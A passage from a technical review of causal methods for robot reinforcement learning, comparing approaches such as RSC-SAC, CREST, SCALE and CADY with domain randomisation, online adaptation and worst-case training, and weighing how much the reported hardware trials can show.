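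In training for the Lift task, for example, green cubes are always on the left of the table and red cubes are always on the right. The swap can turn a green cube on the left red, and the test puts red cubes on the left, so the shift is close to what the algorithm trained on. The test therefore measures whether the method works on the problem it was designed for.

RSC-SAC worked in simulation. Ding and colleagues compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it builds on, and with six methods meant to be more robust. Scores are scaled so that 1 equals SAC's reward under training conditions.

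| Task | Pairing reversed in the test | SAC | Best of the six | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | cube's colour and side of the table | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Stack | positions of the cube and the plate | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | slant of the dirty strip and position of a cube | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door | distance of the door and height of the handle | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

In four simulated driving tasks, RSC-SAC scored between 0.99 and 1.04 after the shift. It also scored at least 0.92 on all eight tasks under training conditions, so the added robustness reduced performance there only slightly. The remaining losses from the shift were largest in Stack and Door, where the robot can't ignore either of the correlated variables.

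Sparsity alone explains some of the gain. Penalising SAC for using many inputs made it more robust to irrelevant cues such as colour, but not in tasks where both variables matter. In a driving task where another car behaves differently in the test, removing the causal graph cut RSC-SAC's score from 1.02 to 0.51, and removing the swaps cut it to 0.66. In a task with a pedestrian crossing, the same changes cut the score only from 1.04 to 0.87 and 0.96, respectively.

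RSC-SAC gave little protection against a shift outside its assumptions. When the researchers added strong random noise in Lift, RSC-SAC scored 0.44, SAC 0.46 and one of the ordinary worst-case methods 0.51. With noise a tenth as strong, RSC-SAC did nearly as well as that worst-case method.

Swapping values can also create impossible situations. If the gripper is holding a cube and the program changes only the cube's height, the cube hangs in the air. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that some swaps break real causal relations. Performance stayed good with 20% to 70% of the data altered, but fell sharply above 80%.

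None of the seven comparison methods trained with the paired variables drawn independently. Drawing them independently is easy in a simulator and would remove the correlation without a causal graph. The results therefore support RSC-SAC mainly when designers can't vary the training conditions or don't know which variables to vary.

### Recombining objects that don't touch

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) presents CoDA, a method that combines object movements from different recordings. Two objects move independently when they are not in contact, so CoDA avoids impossible combinations by checking whether objects are interacting. For example, if an arm pushes a cube in one recording and a ball rolls freely in another, CoDA can combine the cube's movement from the first with the ball's from the second.

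CoDA rejects a combination if the original movement depended on something else, for instance if the ball was bouncing off another object. It also rejects a combination that brings objects together, because they would no longer move independently. The method requires information about when objects interact, but it doesn't need a model that predicts their motion.

Combining a thousand recorded movements of the cube with a thousand of the ball gives up to a million pairs. Training on these pairs should stop a policy from relying on a correlation between the two objects' positions. However, each movement still comes from a recording, so the new data contain no cubes heavier or tables more slippery than those recorded.

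*MoCoDA* (2022), by Pitis, Creager, Mandlekar and Garg, adds a learned dynamics model. The program generates new combinations of states and actions, predicts what happens next, and trains a policy on the results. Designers can choose combinations to suit a new task, including ones that never occurred in the recordings. However, any errors in the learned model enter the training data.

MoCoDA was one of the six robust methods that RSC-SAC outperformed. It scored between 0.01 and 0.50 after the shifts, but it had scored only 0.41 to 0.79 under training conditions. Ding and colleagues gave it an approximate graph instead of the true one, which may have degraded the data it generated, so the comparison doesn't show how MoCoDA performs with a correct graph.

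Contacts are a problem for all these methods because they change which links matter during an episode. A cube's motion depends on the gripper while the gripper holds it, but not after release. CDL and GRADER use one graph for the whole episode, so the network must learn that the gripper matters only at close range. This keeps the link available for the next contact, but it also means that an unfamiliar gripper position can disturb the prediction for a cube on the far side of the table.

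A graph that changes with the state would avoid this, but the program must then choose the right graph in unfamiliar conditions. Wang and colleagues tested one such method, Neural Production Systems, on their colour-changing objects. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 35.7% when the objects moved to unfamiliar positions, while CDL stayed at 97.3%. They suggest that unfamiliar values can make such a method select the wrong cause. Neural Production Systems was also at a disadvantage because it allows each object only one cause at a time, and the task involved several.

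### Imagined episodes and camera images

A wrong graph can do more harm when a policy trains mainly on a model's predictions. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), a non-causal method, starts from recorded states and uses a group of neural networks to predict what would follow. Caron and colleagues point out that small errors compound as these predicted episodes get longer, while the share of real data usually shrinks during training. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of a serious error, a 20-step episode has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

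The causal version of MBPO is meant to keep false relations, such as the one between the light and the reward in the door example, out of the imagined data. Missing relations can also do harm. If the graph lacks the link between an obstacle and the arm, the policy can practise thousands of imagined movements through the obstacle without a collision.

Better exploration could help find such links. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) trains an exploration policy to seek situations where the learned graph increases the robot's control over what happens next. The method periodically updates the graph with the new data. This raises the question of how a physical robot can learn about collisions without having too many of them.

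Images are harder still. Wang and colleagues assume that, given the current state and action, each variable changes independently of the others. Pixels violate this assumption because one moving cube changes hundreds of them together. A robot with a camera would first have to turn the image into a list of objects and their properties. If it mistook a shadow for a cube, even a perfect graph would be applied to the wrong facts. Wang and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues in both their papers, skipped this step by taking the variables from the simulator.

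*CAG-WAM* (2026) trains a robot manipulation policy from image observations and a written instruction. The policy proposes several short action sequences, and the method scores each by its "causal action gain", which describes the future change associated with that sequence. Training uses these scores to adjust the policy. The score concerns the effect of a whole action sequence, so it doesn't require a graph of separate objects, but it also can't show whether the robot has linked its success to an object's weight or only to its colour.

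## Tests of causal methods on physical robots

A physical robot usually has to infer the positions of objects from camera images. It may use an encoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers, and the encoder can itself fail when conditions change.

### Image encoders and a robot finger

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders and 11,520 policies to find out which encoders lead to robust policies. They used one three-jointed finger of the TriFinger robot and an adapted version of CausalWorld. The finger has two seconds to touch a fixed cube in the reaching task and four seconds to move a cube to a goal in the pushing task.

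Each encoder learned to compress a simulated image into ten numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the image. The images varied in seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. Half of the encoders also learned from a form of weak supervision that encourages disentanglement. The trained encoders ranged from poorly to almost perfectly disentangled.

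The researchers then froze the encoders and trained policies with soft actor-critic. Each policy received the ten numbers and the joint angles and speeds, and for the pushing task it also received the goal position. The encoders had trained on cubes of eight colours, but the policies trained on only four of those colours. The researchers could therefore test changes that were new only to the policy separately from changes that were also new to the encoder.

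| Test | New to the policy | New to the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Four training colours | nothing | nothing |
| Four other colours from the encoder's images | colour | nothing |
| Colours outside the encoder's images | colour | colour |
| Sphere instead of a cube | shape, and in some tests colour | shape, and in some tests colour |
| Real robot | camera images and physics | camera images |

Training a policy for every encoder takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried a test that takes far less. They trained a small network to predict the seven factors from an encoder's ten numbers, using images of cubes in some colours, and measured its errors on images with other colours. The score excludes errors in predicting colour. Learning to reach takes about a thousand times as much computation as this prediction test, and learning to push takes about ten times as much as learning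 to reach.

The prediction test was a good guide to how well a policy performed with colours that were new to the encoder, but the policy's reward in training was not. In reaching, the rank correlation between an encoder's prediction score and its policies' reward was about 0.8, where 1 means that both rank the encoders in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation with reward was close to zero for four standard measures of disentanglement.

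Disentanglement correlated weakly with reward when the colours were new only to the policy. But the more disentangled encoders also tended to preserve more information about the cube's position, which could have produced the correlation by itself. To check, the researchers estimated the expected reward for each encoder based on how accurately a small network could recover the factors from that encoder's output. Disentanglement did not explain the remaining differences in reward.

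Ordinary policy networks are not designed to exploit separate components, so the researchers repeated the whole experiment with a penalty that pushed each policy to use fewer inputs. The penalty generally improved performance under distribution shift, but disentanglement still showed no clear benefit.

The researchers ran 960 reaching policies on the real finger without further training, using a red cube in two positions. Red was a training colour, but the real images were new to the encoder. Many policies came close to the cube, although none had trained with domain randomisation. Encoders that had done better in the prediction test, especially on real images, tended to produce policies that worked better on the real finger. Adding noise to the encoder's training images also helped.

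Träuble and colleagues then picked 50 policies whose encoders had scored well on real images and tested them with green and blue cubes. Averaged over four cube positions, about 80% of these policies brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube. Five centimeters is a generous margin when the task is to touch the cube, and an average can hide a complete miss at one position. They did not test a matching group of low-scoring policies on these cubes, so the 80% doesn't show how much the selection helped. For pushing, they show three successful episodes on the real robot and report no success rate.

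These results weaken one argument for causal representations, that separating the factors of a scene is enough to make a policy ignore the irrelevant ones. They don't settle whether causal representations help, because a disentangled encoder can separate colour and position without any information about what affects what. The simulator also sampled the cube's colour independently of its position during policy training, so the policy couldn't learn to predict position from colour. A new colour therefore tested the policy on an unfamiliar value rather than on a broken correlation, the case where a causal representation should help most.

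The prediction test is also limited because it needs labelled images from the shifted conditions. Designers can therefore use it to help choose an encoder only for a change they expect, such as a move from simulation to a particular laboratory.

### Choosing a policy's inputs by intervention

If irrelevant inputs make a policy fragile, designers can remove them before training. In *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning of Robot Manipulation Policies*, Lee, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use interventions in a simulator to decide which inputs to remove. (Tabitha Lee, the lead author, is not the Lee who led the work on the blind walking policy.) Their method, CREST, needs an approximate simulator, a list of variables that can be changed one at a time, and a controller with a few adjustable settings.

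In the main task, a robot arm has to stack one block on another while eight more blocks lie on the table. Each block has seven variables: two position coordinates, a rotation, a height and three numbers for colour. The ten blocks therefore give 70 possible inputs. The policy observes the scene once and outputs three distances for a fixed routine, in which the arm lifts the block, moves it sideways and lowers it. A conventional controller carries out the movement, so the policy has a narrower task than one that issues motor commands many times a second.

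CREST works as follows:

1. It draws a random scene and finds three distances that solve the task in that scene.
2. It changes one variable, such as the colour of the fourth block, and runs the same movement again. If the movement now fails, the variable is relevant.
3. For each relevant variable, it solves the changed scene and searches for the smallest set of distances that must change. This shows which variables each distance depends on.

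For stacking, CREST found the right five inputs, namely the positions of the two blocks and the height of the lower one. The height of the block being moved might seem to matter as well, but it cancels out. Let $h_0$ be the height of the moving block and $h_1$ the height of the block it has to land on. The moving block's centre starts at $\tfrac{1}{2}h_0$ above the table and has to end at $h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_0$, so it must rise by

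$$\left(h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_0\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}h_0 = h_1$$

The researchers compared three kinds of policy, all trained by reinforcement learning. The first took all 70 inputs, and the second took only the five that CREST selected. The third used a separate small network for each distance, and each network took only the inputs relevant to its distance.

A simulated test changed the colours of the blocks, which have no effect on stacking. The researchers trained ten copies of each policy on half of the range of colours and moved them to a more detailed simulator. Without more training, four of the ten full-input policies solved the task with familiar colours, but none did with the unfamiliar colours. Seven of the five-input policies solved it with familiar colours and six with unfamiliar ones, compared with ten and nine of the separate networks. A policy that never receives colour can't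 respond to a change in it, so the small drops in the last two groups presumably come from chance variation.

The physical test used a Franka Panda arm and ten blocks of different colours, with two possible heights. The researchers shuffled the blocks by hand before each attempt and ran each policy ten times. They also ran a "ground truth" policy that used the correct formula, to measure the errors from the camera and the arm.

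| Policy | Inputs | Mean placement error | Within 2.5 cm | Block stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 70 | 3.3 cm | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Relevant inputs only | 5 | 1.8 cm | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Separate networks | 5 | 1.4 cm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct formula | – | 0.9 cm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The gain in accuracy is convincing even with so few attempts. If the full-input and five-input policies were equally good, a gap as large as 3 against 9 would occur only about 2% of the time. The evidence on stacking is weaker, because equally good policies would produce a gap as large as 1 against 6 about 6% of the time, and 1 against 4 about 30% of the time. The best learned policy failed to stack the block in four of its ten attempts. The correct formula's perfect score suggests that the camera and arm were accurate enough for the task.

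The hardware test involved the ordinary shift from simulation to reality, without the colour shift from the simulated experiment. The researchers also removed part of that ordinary shift themselves. They typed in the height of each block because the camera couldn't measure it reliably, and before each attempt they rejected any of the camera's other estimates that were clearly wrong. A robot working alone would have to deal with those errors itself.

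The comparison also doesn't show that designers need causal discovery to get this benefit. An engineer who worked out the formula above would choose the same five inputs. A penalty on unnecessary inputs, like the one Träuble and colleagues used, might also have removed many of the other 65, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one. CREST would be more valuable in a task where nobody can write down the formula, provided the simulator is accurate enough to show which variables matter.

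Their other task, opening a crate, ran only in simulation and tested the method against a change in a relevant mechanism. The researchers trained policies in a simplified simulator that ignored forces, then moved them to a detailed one where they varied the stiffness of the crate's hinge. All the policies needed further training, and more of it when the hinge was stiffer. With the stiffest hinge, the policy with only relevant inputs needed 16 rounds of updates on average, compared with 27 for the full-input policy. The version with separate networks did worse than the full-input policy when the hinge was less stiff. Removing irrelevant inputs can therefore speed up adaptation, but the policy still has to learn how hard to pull.

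### From one policy to several skills

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Causal Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2024), extends CREST to tasks in which different variables matter in different situations. The extension, SCALE, runs CREST's interventions on many simulated scenes and groups the scenes by which variables are relevant. It then trains one skill per group, along with a model that predicts in which scenes each skill will succeed. The robot uses the skill with the best prediction for the current scene.

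SCALE depends on the same one-at-a-time interventions, and an example in the thesis shows how they can fail. In a simulated task, an arm without a camera or touch sensor had to insert a peg into a hole by sliding it against nearby walls. One skill used two walls to find its position. When SCALE moved either wall alone, the skill still succeeded by using the other, so SCALE classified both walls as irrelevant and produced a skill with no inputs. SCALE avoided using this skill because others had higher predicted success. The same error could occur in a safety-critical system with redundant sensors or supports.

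The thesis lists physical tests of CREST and SCALE only for block stacking. The SCALE test used five blocks and 36 possible inputs, and SCALE learned three skills with four, five and six inputs. Unlike the CREST policies in the earlier test, all the policies in this test learned by regression, fitting a function to solutions already found in simulation. The thesis compares linear functions and neural networks, with ten attempts on the real arm for each policy.

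| Policy | Type of function | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE, three skills | linear | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| CREST inputs only | linear | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| All 36 inputs | linear | 86% | 5 of 10 |
| SCALE, three skills | neural network | 63% | 8 of 10 |
| CREST inputs only | neural network | 61% | 7 of 10 |
| All 36 inputs | neural network | 10% | 1 of 10 |
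| Correct formula | – | 96% | 9 of 10 |

The neural network with all 36 inputs performed as badly in simulation as on the real arm, so its failures are not evidence about distribution shift. The 585 training examples were probably too few for it to learn which inputs to ignore. Selecting the inputs made learning easier, and that advantage remained on the real arm.

The full-input linear policy is more informative, because its success rate fell from 86% in simulation to 50% on the robot. A policy with a true success rate of 86% has less than a 1% chance of succeeding five or fewer times in ten attempts, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. Lee observed that this policy tended to lift the block too little and knocked the lower block away. Its average placement error was slightly smaller than that of SCALE's linear skills (0.8 cm against 1.0 cm), so average error can be a poor predictor of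 failure. However, two equally good policies run ten times each would still show a gap as wide as 9 successes against 5 about 14% of the time.

The choice of regression method also put the full-input policy at a disadvantage. The linear policies on the real arm used Bayesian ridge regression, which shrinks the fitted weights towards zero. In simulation, ordinary least squares, which doesn't shrink the weights, raised the full-input policy's success rate to 90%, the same as CREST's. The thesis doesn't report testing this version on the real arm, so the hardware result may overstate the benefit of selecting inputs.

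In another simulated experiment, a policy with the right inputs still failed outside its training conditions. The robot had to build a tower of five blocks, which required placing blocks much higher than in training. SCALE and CREST had both used interventions to choose their inputs. SCALE's linear skills completed the tower in 48% of attempts, but a linear policy with CREST's five inputs never did. None of the neural networks completed a tower either, while the correct formula succeeded in 70% of attempts.

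### Planning with an uncertain graph

CREST selects a single set of inputs and can wrongly leave out something the robot needs. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) instead give each possible causal link a probability. Their model, CADY, predicts how a robot's state will change, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions. For each prediction, CADY draws a random graph according to the link probabilities and blocks the inputs that the graph leaves out, so an uncertain link is included in some predictions but not others.

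To estimate the probabilities, the researchers first train a dense model $\mathcal{M}$ that can use every input. They then calculate how much each input $i$ contributes to each predicted variable $j$, using a method called integrated gradients:

$$\text{IG}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{M}_j\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the actual input and $x'$ is a reference input of zeros. The integral adds up the effect of input $i$ on the prediction as all inputs move from the reference to their actual values. The program takes the cube root of each contribution's size, divides by the largest, and keeps the result between 0.02 and 0.98.

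Integrated gradients measures what the trained model relies on, which may differ from what causes what in the world. For example, the dense model of the cube and the distant ball wrongly added $0.02\,y$ to the cube's predicted movement. If the arm's push contributes 5 cm to the prediction and the ball contributes 2 mm, the ratio is 0.04, and its cube root is about 0.34. The false link would then appear in about a third of the sampled graphs. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients is not a test of causality, so they call the model "causally-informed".

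CADY's numerical results come from simulation. Adding noise to the sensor readings of a simulated arm that pushes an object reduced CADY's performance by 13 percentage points less than that of PETS, the dense planning method that also served as a comparison for GRADER. Replacing CADY's random graphs with a single fixed one, to isolate the benefit of representing uncertainty about the graph, lowered performance by 5.8% on the arm and 3.2% on a simpler balancing task. Representing this uncertainty therefore seems to help, but not by much.

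The methods differed more when a simulated wheeled robot, the Jackal, drove across uneven ground with noise in its position estimate. The researchers ran each method 40 times at each noise level while varying the planner's settings. The table gives success rates at three noise levels.

| Route | Noise variance | CADY | PETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0 | 100% | 45% |
| Easier | 0.2 | 100% | 93% |
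| Easier | 0.5 | 72% | 40% |
| Steep | 0 | 68% | 0% |
| Steep | 0.2 | 5% | 7% |
| Steep | 0.5 | 3% | 15% |

CADY clearly outperformed PETS even without noise, so much of its lead in the other conditions may reflect better planning in general. On the steep route, it lost nearly all of that lead as noise increased. PETS did much better on the easier route with moderate noise than with none, which suggests that something other than sensitivity to noise limited its performance.

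The researchers also ran CADY on a physical Jackal's onboard computer, using a model trained on simulated data. The model is small enough to run there because it needs less than 1/250 of the computation that PETS needs for the same robot. The physical runs were field demonstrations, and the researchers reported neither the number of trials nor a comparison with another method. The runs show that CADY can drive a real robot, but only the simulations support the claim that it is more robust than a dense model.

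### Related evidence from imitation learning

Two other hardware studies are relevant, but their policies learned from demonstrations and not by reinforcement learning.

Chahine and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, trained drones to fly to a target using camera images. A liquid network describes its internal state $x$ with a differential equation:

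$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I)\right]x + f(x, I)\,A$$

where $I$ is the input, $\tau$ is a time constant, $A$ is a learned constant and $f$ is a small neural network. Because $f$ depends on the input, the input affects how quickly the state changes. The drones with liquid networks could still reach their targets when the scenery differed greatly from that in the demonstrations. Several other types of network trained for the same task were less robust.

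Chahine and colleagues describe liquid networks as causal, but the term refers to the network's mathematical form, which resembles equations that neuroscientists use to model how one brain region influences another. The network doesn't contain a graph of the drone, the target and the trees. It also differs from the networks it was tested against in ways unrelated to causality, such as how it handles time. The experiment supports using this architecture for visual navigation, but it can't show that a causal property produced the gain.

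*CUPID* gives more direct evidence about a misleading cue. Its book-pulling arm relied on the background colour and succeeded in 44% of trials. The researchers used trial runs to estimate how each demonstration had influenced the policy's successes and failures. Retraining the policy without the demonstrations that contributed most to failure raised its success rate to 84%.

The *CUPID* method estimates a counterfactual: how well the policy would have performed without a given demonstration. But this counterfactual is about the training data, and the method neither learns nor uses a causal model of books and shelves. It also needs trial runs that reveal the policy's mistakes. Mistakes with books do little harm, but designers of a surgical robot would have to find them in simulation or on a dummy. Even after the repair, the arm failed in about one attempt in six.

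### What the trials add up to

The table lists the physical tests with reported outcomes, plus the Jackal demonstration. It doesn't include every causal method for robots. For example, it omits *Causal Policy Gradient for Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation* (2023), which concerns robots that drive and use an arm at the same time.

| Study | Learning method | Causal component | Shift | Real trials | Strongest non-causal comparator on hardware | Result |
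|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Träuble and colleagues, red cube | reinforcement learning | none; the study measured disentanglement | simulation to reality | 1,920 (two for each of 960 policies) | none, since no policy was causal | prediction score correlated with success |
| Träuble and colleagues, green and blue cubes | reinforcement learning | none | simulation to reality, new colours | four cube positions for each of 50 policies | none | about 80% of policies within 5 cm on average |
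| Lee and colleagues, CREST | reinforcement learning | inputs chosen by intervention | simulation to reality | 10 per policy | policy with all 70 inputs | 6 of 10 stacked, against 1 of 10 |
| Lee, SCALE | regression on simulated solutions | several skills, inputs chosen by intervention | simulation to reality | 10 per policy | linear policy with all 36 inputs | 9 of 10 stacked, against 5 of 10 |
| Murillo-González and colleagues, CADY | learned dynamics model with a planner | probabilities for causal links | simulation to reality | demonstration, no count | none | robot drove in the field |
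| *CUPID* | imitation learning | estimated influence of each demonstration | background colour no longer matches the required pull | percentages only | same policy trained on all demonstrations | 84% success, against 44% |

Of these tests, only the book-pulling one deliberately broke a correlation that the policy had learned. The reinforcement-learning tests moved a policy from simulation to reality, which changes many things slightly at once. The clearest prediction of causal theory is about broken correlations, so it remains largely untested on physical robots for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

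The tests also have far too few trials to support a safety claim. A policy that succeeds in all ten attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With nine successes in ten, as in SCALE's best result, the upper limit is 39%. Träuble and colleagues ran many more trials, but their 1,920 two-second attempts with the red cube amount to about an hour of operation, divided among 960 policies. Demonstrating even the least demanding performance level for machinery would take 30,000 failure-free hours.

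Small trials can detect large differences between policies, such as 3 successes against 10, but not the smaller improvements that matter once a robot is fairly reliable. If an ordinary policy fails in 1% of attempts and a causal one in 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one attempt a minute, that is more than three days of continuous operation per policy. A laboratory could manage this if the robot can reset its own task, but it would take much longer if a person had to shuffle ten blocks by hand before every attempt.

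## How causal methods compare with randomisation, adaptation and safety filters

Most of the causal methods tested on hardware were compared with a policy or model that used every available input. Roboticists already have stronger tools: randomising the simulator, letting the policy adapt as it moves, training it against an adversary, or putting a safety filter between the policy and the motors. A causal method is worth its extra complexity only if it adds something to these.

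### Randomisation as intervention

Domain randomisation is arguably a causal method. A simulator that randomises a block's colour independently of its weight intervenes on colour, just as repainting the block would. Colour then carries no information about weight, so ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that relies on the force sensor.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, developed this idea for policies that work from camera images. Their first theorem states that the data identify the direct causes of the reward if the reward depends linearly on the state variables, with Gaussian noise, and training includes an intervention on every variable. The interventions need not look realistic, as long as whatever differs in the real world also varies in training. Their second theorem states that interventions are always safe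 to use if they leave the rewards and the relevant dynamics unchanged. Recolouring the table meets this condition, but recolouring the target may change the rewards if the task is to reach a red one.

Randomisation still leaves a network free to memorise its training scenes. To discourage this, their method, IBIT, encodes pairs of images as $z_i$ and $z_j$ and trains the encoder to minimise

$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |\hat{R}(z_i) - \hat{R}(z_j)| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_i, a_i),\, \hat{P}(\cdot \mid z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

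where $\hat{R}$ is the predicted reward, $\hat{P}$ the predicted next encoding under the policy's action, and $W_2$ a distance between probability distributions. Two images of the arm in the same pose above different tables lead to the same reward and the same next pose, so the formula pulls their encodings together.

A second version, IBIT-REx, also penalises uneven prediction errors across the training environments:

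$$\beta\, \text{Var}(\mathcal{R}_1, \dots, \mathcal{R}_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} \mathcal{R}_e$$

where $\mathcal{R}_e$ is the error in environment $e$. Errors of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same sum as errors of 0.3 and 0.3, but the penalty favours the even pair, on the theory that a relation which holds equally well everywhere is more likely to be causal.

The researchers tested IBIT and IBIT-REx on four simulated tasks with a Sawyer arm and a reaching task with a Jaco arm, using table and background colours that were absent from training. They compared them with plain soft actor-critic (SAC), trained on the same randomised scenes, and with DrQ, which also shifts and crops the images. The paper presents the results as curves averaged over ten seeds, without a table of scores. Every method struggled to open a window. On the other tasks, policies trained without the invariance objective did well in familiar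 scenes but failed in new ones, while IBIT and IBIT-REx generalised.

On a physical Jaco arm, the best IBIT policy touched the target in 8 of 10 attempts, the best IBIT-REx policy in 7 and the best DrQ policy in 5. If the IBIT and DrQ policies were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 8 against 5 would occur about 35% of the time. The argument for the extra objective therefore depends on the simulation results.

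Mozifian and colleagues randomised only appearance. They suggest that an extreme friction coefficient would work the same way, but friction changes the dynamics, so their second theorem doesn't cover it. Unlike the colour of a table, a slippery floor should change how a policy acts.

### Randomising what the policy should respond to

*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a robot-learning toolkit, gives a small example of randomised dynamics in which a simulated drone had to balance an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physical parameters, and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 randomised test episodes, the fixed-parameter policy earned an average reward of 440 and the randomised policy 643, although the randomised policy had earned slightly less in training. Rewards varied widely between episodes (standard deviations of 176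 and 232). The test apparently used the same 10% range, so it measured robustness only within the training range.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared the effects of varying five factors for vision-language-action models, which are general-purpose policies that follow written instructions. Varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter, both in simulation and on real robots. Varying all five worked best. A policy can't simply ignore camera position or table height, since a robot that reaches for the old table height will miss. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to compensate for a change, which an objective that removes irrelevant features would not teach.

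Designers still have to choose the ranges, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls a data-design problem. They can widen the ranges step by step or fit them to recordings from the real robot. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), fitting the ranges has produced better transfer than setting uniform ranges by hand. Earlier work had not shown whether the fitted ranges converge on the real dynamics as data accumulate, or how much they narrow the sim-to-real gap, so the paper develops statistical guarantees to answer both questions. Motor commands are normally continuous, but every known bound on the sim-to-real gap under randomisation assumes a finite set of actions, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole balanced on a cart.

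### Adapting to recent motion

A policy that works for every friction value may be too cautious on a floor with good grip. Online adaptation instead estimates the current conditions while the robot moves. In rapid motor adaptation, a method for walking robots, designers first train a policy in simulation, giving it a short vector that encodes hidden properties such as friction and payload. They then train a second network to estimate this vector from the robot's recent joint readings and actions. If the legs move less than expected for the commands given, the estimate shifts towards a heavier load, and the policy adjusts within a few steps. The blind ANYmal policy, which coped with an unfamiliar 10 kg load, has a related teacher-and-student design.

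Later methods rely on longer histories. *Planning for Change* (Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker, 2026) cites LocoFormer, a 2025 walking policy that adapts over a long context after training with aggressive randomisation, as an example of strong generalisation. The paper also points out that training over such broad conditions takes a lot of computation and can't cover every case in tasks with complex contact.

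Adaptation often works without identifying which cause has changed. The impulse needed to slide a block a distance $d$ is $m\sqrt{2\mu g d}$, so the robot needs only the product $m\sqrt{\mu}$ to plan its next push. A 1 kg block on a floor with friction coefficient 0.4 and a 2 kg block on a floor with friction coefficient 0.1 have the same product. The same push slides them equally far, so a network can't distinguish them from their sliding and doesn't need to. The difference matters when the task changes to lifting, because the second block needs twice the force. A causal model that separates mass from friction would then have an advantage, provided that the robot had made some movement that distinguishes the two blocks.

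Adaptation also requires evidence that conditions have changed, and a robot may not detect ice until it slips. The network that estimates conditions was also trained on simulated histories, so its estimates may be poor when a fault produces motion unlike any in the simulator.

### Training for the worst case

Worst-case training maximises the lowest return over a set of allowed conditions, often by letting an adversary search for harmful disturbances while the policy learns to withstand them. It doesn't require anyone to specify which variables are causes. The method suits pushes, noise and errors of bounded size, and it made the ANYmal robot harder to topple.

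*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024) compares three training methods: adding random noise to the agent's actions, changing them adversarially, and rewarding varied behaviour. Agents trained with disturbed actions tended to have lower worst-case costs without performing worse overall. Some then transferred to a changed environment without any safety violations, unlike agents trained without disturbances.

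Earlier guarantees of safe transfer held only if the safety-related dynamics stayed the same. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) first make an agent robust in a controlled environment, where violations do no harm, and then use it in an environment with different dynamics. They prove that the transfer is safe under an assumption they call mild, and in their experiments the policies were robust to changed dynamics. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach using randomisation. Its authors consider plain randomisation practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, and propose a pessimistic version with a guarantee.

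The weakness of these methods is the choice of allowed conditions. Small, independent disturbances don't include a broken correlation. When a correlation broke, ordinary worst-case methods performed much worse than RSC-SAC, the causal method of Ding and colleagues.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Saxena and colleagues let the learned policy do the part it does well and then switch it off. In their simulated tasks, an arm pushes a block or picks it up and carries it. The policy moves the gripper to the block, and at first contact a supervisor passes control to bounded extremum seeking, a method that needs no model of the block or the table. It sets each direction of motion $i$ to

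$$a_i = \Delta t \sqrt{\alpha \omega_i}\, \cos(\omega_i t + k J)$$

where $J$ is mainly the distance from block to goal, $\omega_i$ is a separate frequency for each direction, $\Delta t$ is the step size, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are settings. The gripper makes small oscillations. A movement that shortens the distance slows the cosine's progress slightly, so it lasts longer than one that lengthens it, and on average the block drifts towards the goal. The drift has the right direction whatever the friction.

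For a goal that moves at up to $v_g$ and friction that can push the block off course at up to $M$, the researchers prove that the averaged motion reaches the goal within

$$T \le \frac{\text{starting distance}}{\tfrac{1}{2}k\alpha - M - v_g}$$

If the starting distance is 30 cm, $\tfrac{1}{2}k\alpha$ is 15 cm/s, $M$ is 3 cm/s and $v_g$ is 2 cm/s, the limit is 3 seconds. In theory, a larger $k\alpha$ can make the limit arbitrarily short, but a real arm has a top speed. The proof also assumes that the gripper stays in contact with the block.

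The policy was trained on a table with friction 1.0, then tested on patches with friction 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Alone, it lost the block on the roughest patch. Extremum seeking alone never found a useful pushing direction and drove the block off the table. The two combined got the block to the goal, and also followed a goal moving in a circle. These are example simulation runs without success rates, so they show that the combination can work but not how often. The supervisor can't yet return control to the policy if the gripper loses contact. Extremum seeking also needs a usable measurement of the distance to the goal, so it doesn't help if the shift has corrupted the camera data.

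### Correcting one action

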